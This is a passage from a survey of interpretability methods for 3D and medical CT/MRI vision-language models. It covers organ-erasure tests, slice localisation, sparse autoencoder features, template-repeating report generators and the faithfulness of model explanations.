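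To confirm the account of "small", researchers could swap "small" and "short" in thousands of descriptions, including ones that the model already understands. They could also reduce an object's height but not its width, and check whether "short" becomes more likely while "small" does not. Neither experiment would locate the cause inside the model. *Can 3D Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Natural Language?* (2024) comes closer to locating the cause for models that fail on reworded sentences. The text encoder gave the original and reworded sentences similar vectors, but these vectors became less similar in the module that combines text with 3D features, so the weakness probably arises there.

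### When a description says "because"

Suppose a 3D language model answers, "This is a chair because it has a back and four legs." Looking at the object can confirm that it has these parts, but not that the model used them to recognise it. Like the text generator in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, the model could write what people usually write about chairs, regardless of how it recognised this one. If it wrote the reason after the answer, the reason can't have influenced the answer. The same applies to a model that writes reports on CT scans.

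Researchers could test the claim by deleting the points that form the legs and asking again. If the model still answers "chair" and still mentions four legs, its stated reason did not depend on the legs in the scan. If deleting the back changes the answer to "stool", but deleting as many points elsewhere does not, the back affected the answer. Activation patching between the runs with and without the back could then show which tokens account for the change in the answer. The evidence would come from these changes, and the model's explanation would only suggest which points to delete.

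## Explanations for CT and MRI models

Radiologists usually write a report on each CT scan, so these scans come with far more expert text than most other 3D data. Researchers use the reports to train encoders that match scans with text, and to train language models that write reports. They have also begun to edit scans to test the words that both kinds of model attach to them.

### Matching scans with reports

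*NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main encoders. CT-CLIP learned to match 47,149 chest volumes from the CT-RATE dataset with their reports, using a contrastive loss like CLIP's. Merlin, a convolutional network, does the same for 15,331 abdominal scans and also learns from structured clinical codes. COLIPRI is a 3D vision transformer with extra training tasks, such as telling a sentence from its opposite.

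To check for a finding, software compares the scan's vector with two sentences, one saying the finding is present and one saying it is absent, and subtracts the second similarity from the first. If a scan has a similarity of 0.31 to "There is pleural effusion" and 0.27 to "No pleural effusion", the score is 0.04. The score depends on how well the text encoder represents negation, a known weakness of CLIP. It comes from a single vector for the whole scan, so it doesn't show which organ it is based on.

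### One query for each organ

Khlaut, Corbière and colleagues (2026), in *Jolia*, give each part of the body its own vector. They trained Jolia on 74,434 chest and abdominal scans as follows:

1. GPT-5.2 splits each report into single findings and assigns each finding to an organ. This gives separate text for up to 102 concepts, which are mostly organs such as the liver, plus larger regions such as the mediastinum.
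2. An encoder turns the scan into patch tokens. Each concept has a learned query, which attends to the tokens and collects a weighted average of their contents.
3. A contrastive loss matches each patient's liver vector with the liver section of that patient's report, and does the same for every other concept.

Overlaying each token's share of a query's attention on the scan gives an attention map for the query's concept. The liver query learns where to attend without any labels for the liver's location, because its vector has to distinguish one patient's liver text from another's.

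Khlaut and colleagues show maps that concentrate on the right organ for most concepts. For the pancreas and spleen, attention spreads to neighbouring organs, which they attribute partly to the organs' small size and position. These maps are only examples, and the model's higher accuracy helps little in judging them. In a version of Jolia with a convolutional encoder, the average AUROC for detecting findings was 82.3 without queries, 83.4 with 32 arbitrary groups of concepts and 83.9 with 32 anatomical groups. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without anatomical grouping.

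Even a correct organ map would explain only part of a prediction. Jolia's best classifiers use a vector for the whole scan alongside the organ's vector, so evidence from outside the organ can affect the result. When Khlaut and colleagues connected Jolia to a language model to write reports, they passed on only the whole-scan vector, so the organ maps don't explain those reports.

### Erasing the organ

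In *ORGANIC-3D*, Liu, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested whether encoders, including Jolia, rely on the right anatomy. They replaced the organ containing a finding with artificial fat or soft tissue and measured the drop in the encoder's ability to detect the finding. They then subtracted the drop caused by erasing an unrelated organ. In a second test, they swapped "left" and "right" in a sentence and checked whether the correct version still matched the scan better. In a third, they replaced a radiologist-outlined lesion with normal tissue and compared the effect with that of the same edit in a healthy part of the organ.

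| Encoder, chest scans | AUROC for findings | Extra points lost when the right organ is erased | Correct side preferred, per cent | Lesion edit has the larger effect, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CLIP | 73.2 | 1.9 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| COLIPRI | 82.2 | 10.5 | 51.0 | 70.1 |
| Jolia, long prompts | 81.0 | 11.3 | 61.4 | 65.8 |
| ORGANIC-3D | 87.7 | 28.5 | 76.9 | 74.9 |

Random guessing would score 50 in every column except the third. Jolia depends on the relevant organ, but it probably keeps much of its ability to detect a finding after that organ is removed. It could do this by using other findings that often occur with the missing one. COLIPRI detects findings slightly better than Jolia but chooses the correct side only about half the time.

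Liu and colleagues trained their own model, ORGANIC-3D, on scans with erased organs and on mirrored scans, so its large lead in those tests is unsurprising. It was not trained on the lesion edits, where it leads COLIPRI by only about five points.

These experiments test Jolia's scores but not its attention maps. Researchers could test a map directly by erasing the area that the liver query highlights and comparing the effect with that of erasing an equally large area it doesn't highlight. A map can be misleading even when it highlights the right kind of organ. Liu and colleagues show a case in which another encoder, RADAR+, detected a tumour in the right kidney, but hiding parts of the scan showed that its score depended on the left kidney.

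### Finding the slice that a phrase refers to

Radiologists often name the image that shows a finding, as in "hepatic lesion, see series 4, image 38". Ging, Arnold and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Where to Look*, extracted 261,800 such references from one hospital's reports and used them to train an encoder called RadFinder. Given a phrase and a scan, RadFinder estimates the height in the body where the finding lies. It computes one vector for each 12-millimetre layer, compares each vector with the phrase's vector, and turns the similarities into probabilities with a softmax at a temperature of 0.1. If three layers have similarities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, their probabilities are 9, 67 and 24 per cent. The training target also gives some weight to neighbouring layers, because a finding usually extends beyond one slice.

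The table shows results for 1,564 test scans, with one phrase each. SigLIP2 is a model for ordinary 2D images that Ging and colleagues trained further on the same phrases.

| Method | Mean error, millimetres | Within 6 mm, per cent | Within 30 mm, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the middle slice | 95.8 | 4.6 | 20.8 |
| SigLIP2, trained on the phrases | 67.0 | 17.4 | 48.7 |
| RadFinder | 36.3 | 20.3 | 61.8 |

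RadFinder is only slightly better than SigLIP2 at getting within 6 millimetres, so its advantage comes mainly from avoiding large errors. Its mean error is about 12 slices at the median slice thickness of 3 millimetres. That accuracy is useful for finding the right region, but too low for pointing to a small nodule.

A phrase like "hepatic lesion" names the organ, so a model that recognises the liver could come close to the right answer without detecting a lesion. Running the same phrases on scans of patients without the lesion would show how much of the accuracy comes from anatomy alone.

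RadFinder's choice of slice doesn't explain its diagnoses either. Its AUC for diseases on CT-RATE was 83.8 with the slice training and 83.6 without it. So the model can classify scans about as well without learning to locate phrases, and its disease score may depend on other slices.

### Sparse features of CT and MRI slices

The methods above attach text to a whole scan, an organ or a layer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) trains SAEs to name smaller parts of the representation. The Stanford-led team used image vectors from BiomedParse, which specialises in medical images, and DINOv3, a general self-supervised ViT. They cut 1,228 CT and 616 MRI scans into 909,873 separate 2D images. A feature can therefore describe only what one slice shows and cannot distinguish a round nodule from a vessel that continues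 through the next ten slices.

Their SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, so the first features must reconstruct the image vector on their own and later ones add detail. The best versions explained 94.1 per cent of the variance for BiomedParse and 84.1 per cent for DINOv3. SAEs also explained up to 91.5 per cent for a BiomedParse with random weights, so good reconstruction does not show that the features are meaningful.

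Wesp and colleagues also used the features to classify anatomy. They report that ten features kept 87.8 per cent of BiomedParse's original AUC and 82.4 per cent of DINOv3's. These percentages overstate how much performance was kept, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. BiomedParse's AUC fell from 0.907 to about 0.80, so the ten features kept about 73 per cent of its advantage over guessing. For DINOv3, the share was about 61 per cent. On the researchers' scale, the SAEs for the untrained network would score between 67 and 72 per cent.

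The researchers chose 100 features from each model to name, selecting those whose most strongly activating images were most consistent in which organs they showed. For each feature, the vision-language model MedGemma wrote a description based on five images and details such as scan type, anatomy and the patient's age. A second copy of MedGemma then had to pick this description from five candidates. It chose correctly for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with an expected 20 for each model from random guessing.

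This shows that the descriptions are specific, but the test is fairly easy. The second copy judged the same images that the first had described, and the wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, so the choice could be as easy as telling an MRI of the head from a CT of the abdomen. A better test would use new images and wrong descriptions that differ from the correct one only in the organ.

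Researchers can also use the names to search for images. A language model picks the features whose descriptions match a request, and software finds images with similar feature strengths. Wesp and colleagues show one request, for an axial abdominal CT of an elderly patient. The search returned abdominal CT images with DINOv3 but chest images with BiomedParse. Matching the patient's age remains unsolved, and one request is too few to estimate how often the search works.

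The scans also show mostly normal anatomy, so the study doesn't show whether any feature represents a disease. SAEs can be trained on 3D models, as the experiments on the shape autoencoder Dora-VAE showed. Training one on the patch tokens of a 3D CT encoder could produce features that span several slices, and organ erasure could then test whether the features' names are accurate.

### Reports that repeat a template

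*Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models that write whole reports, seemingly the fullest kind of explanation, often write nearly the same report for different patients. CT-CHAT, which combines CT-CLIP's encoder with a language model, gave 28.9 per cent of CT-RATE scans the same template for a normal chest, while the most common template in the radiologists' reports covered only 0.8 per cent. Across four models, the reports mentioned 19 to 30 per cent of the most common findings that were present, but only 0 to 9 per cent of the rarest.

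The cause is not simply that the encoders miss these findings. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues compared three encoders, first with a simple classifier and then with a language model they trained to write reports. The table gives F1 scores for the findings. The last row is for their own system, CLarGen, which detects the findings before it writes about them.

| Source of the findings | With CT-CLIP | With Curia | With HLIP |
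|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 0.385 | 0.464 | 0.512 |
| Language model's report | 0.189 | 0.184 | 0.193 |
| CLarGen's report | 0.342 | 0.431 | 0.486 |

Better encoders hardly improved the ordinary reports. A report can therefore omit a finding that the encoder represents well enough for a simple classifier to detect, so it may not be a complete account of what the encoder detected.

CLarGen's reports contain more of the findings, but they are not explanations either. Its language model works from 18 predicted labels, basic patient data and five reports on other patients, and never receives the scan. Any nodule size in its reports therefore cannot come from the patient's own scan.

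### Answers that don't follow the image

Questions about location test whether the text reflects a scan's 3D content. In *Lost in Volume*, Monon, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write 9,077 such questions from 1,601 CT-RATE reports for their benchmark, CT-SpatialVQA. The questions cover, for example, which lung contains a finding or whether it lies in front of the aorta. Eight medical models for 3D scans answered 34 per cent correctly on average, and the best, CT-CHAT, reached 44 per cent. The models did worse on questions about height and depth than on questions about whether something was central or peripheral.

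Monon and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on prior knowledge. *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026), which presents another CT benchmark, reaches a similar conclusion. However, low accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model ignores the scan or uses it badly. Telling the two apart requires changing or removing the scan.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about ordinary 2D chest X-rays, then replaced each patient's X-ray with one for which the opposite answer was correct. One model answered yes whatever the image showed. Four others used the image but still repeated about half of their originally correct answers after the swap. For example, a model that had correctly reported fluid around the lungs would report it again for a patient who had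 none.

Liu and colleagues tested CT models similarly, by erasing organs from scans. They measured how often a model withdrew a correct finding after they erased the organ it was in, and subtracted the rate when they erased an unrelated organ. On chest scans, the difference was 11 percentage points for CT-CHAT and 67 for NV-Reason-CT. On abdominal scans, it was 1 point for CT-CHAT, which had trained on chest scans, and 46 for NV-Reason-CT. So CT-CHAT usually kept reporting a finding after the organ was erased.

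After Liu and colleagues trained a language model on such erasures, it withdrew 97 per cent of its chest findings and 96 per cent of its abdominal ones. Its answers therefore depend on the organ, but a high rate doesn't show that it identified the right evidence within the organ, because it could be responding to the organ's absence without having detected the disease.

### What experts have checked

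Most of the human checks in these studies concern the text used for training or testing.

| Study | What people checked | Number checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolia | Findings that GPT-5.2 extracted from reports | 100 exams | 97 to 98 per cent of extracted findings correct |
| RadFinder | Slice references extracted from reports | 100 reports | 99 per cent of references correct |
| CT-SpatialVQA | Questions and answers, compared with the reports | about 1,090 questions | 95 per cent agreement |

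A radiologist did the first check, and trained reviewers with relevant backgrounds did the third. None of these checks tested whether a model's explanation was right. Wesp and colleagues say that having experts evaluate their feature descriptions is a key next step.

Myronenko and colleagues did ask radiologists to work with a model's explanations. Their model, NV-Reason-CT, writes out observations and possible diagnoses before its conclusion, which it learned to do partly from recordings of radiologists talking through scans. In a preliminary study, radiologists gave favourable confidence ratings and reported taking half as long to interpret a scan and write the report. These results concern usefulness, and the researchers caution that a plausible explanation may not reflect the model's internal computation.

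Using lesions outlined by radiologists, as Liu and colleagues did, is a better way to involve experts. The outlined lesions come from 464 chest scans, and a further 926 abdominal scans have outlined tumours. The radiologists only had to mark the disease, not judge whether an explanation sounded right. Replacing the marked area with normal tissue then tested whether the model's score depended on that area.
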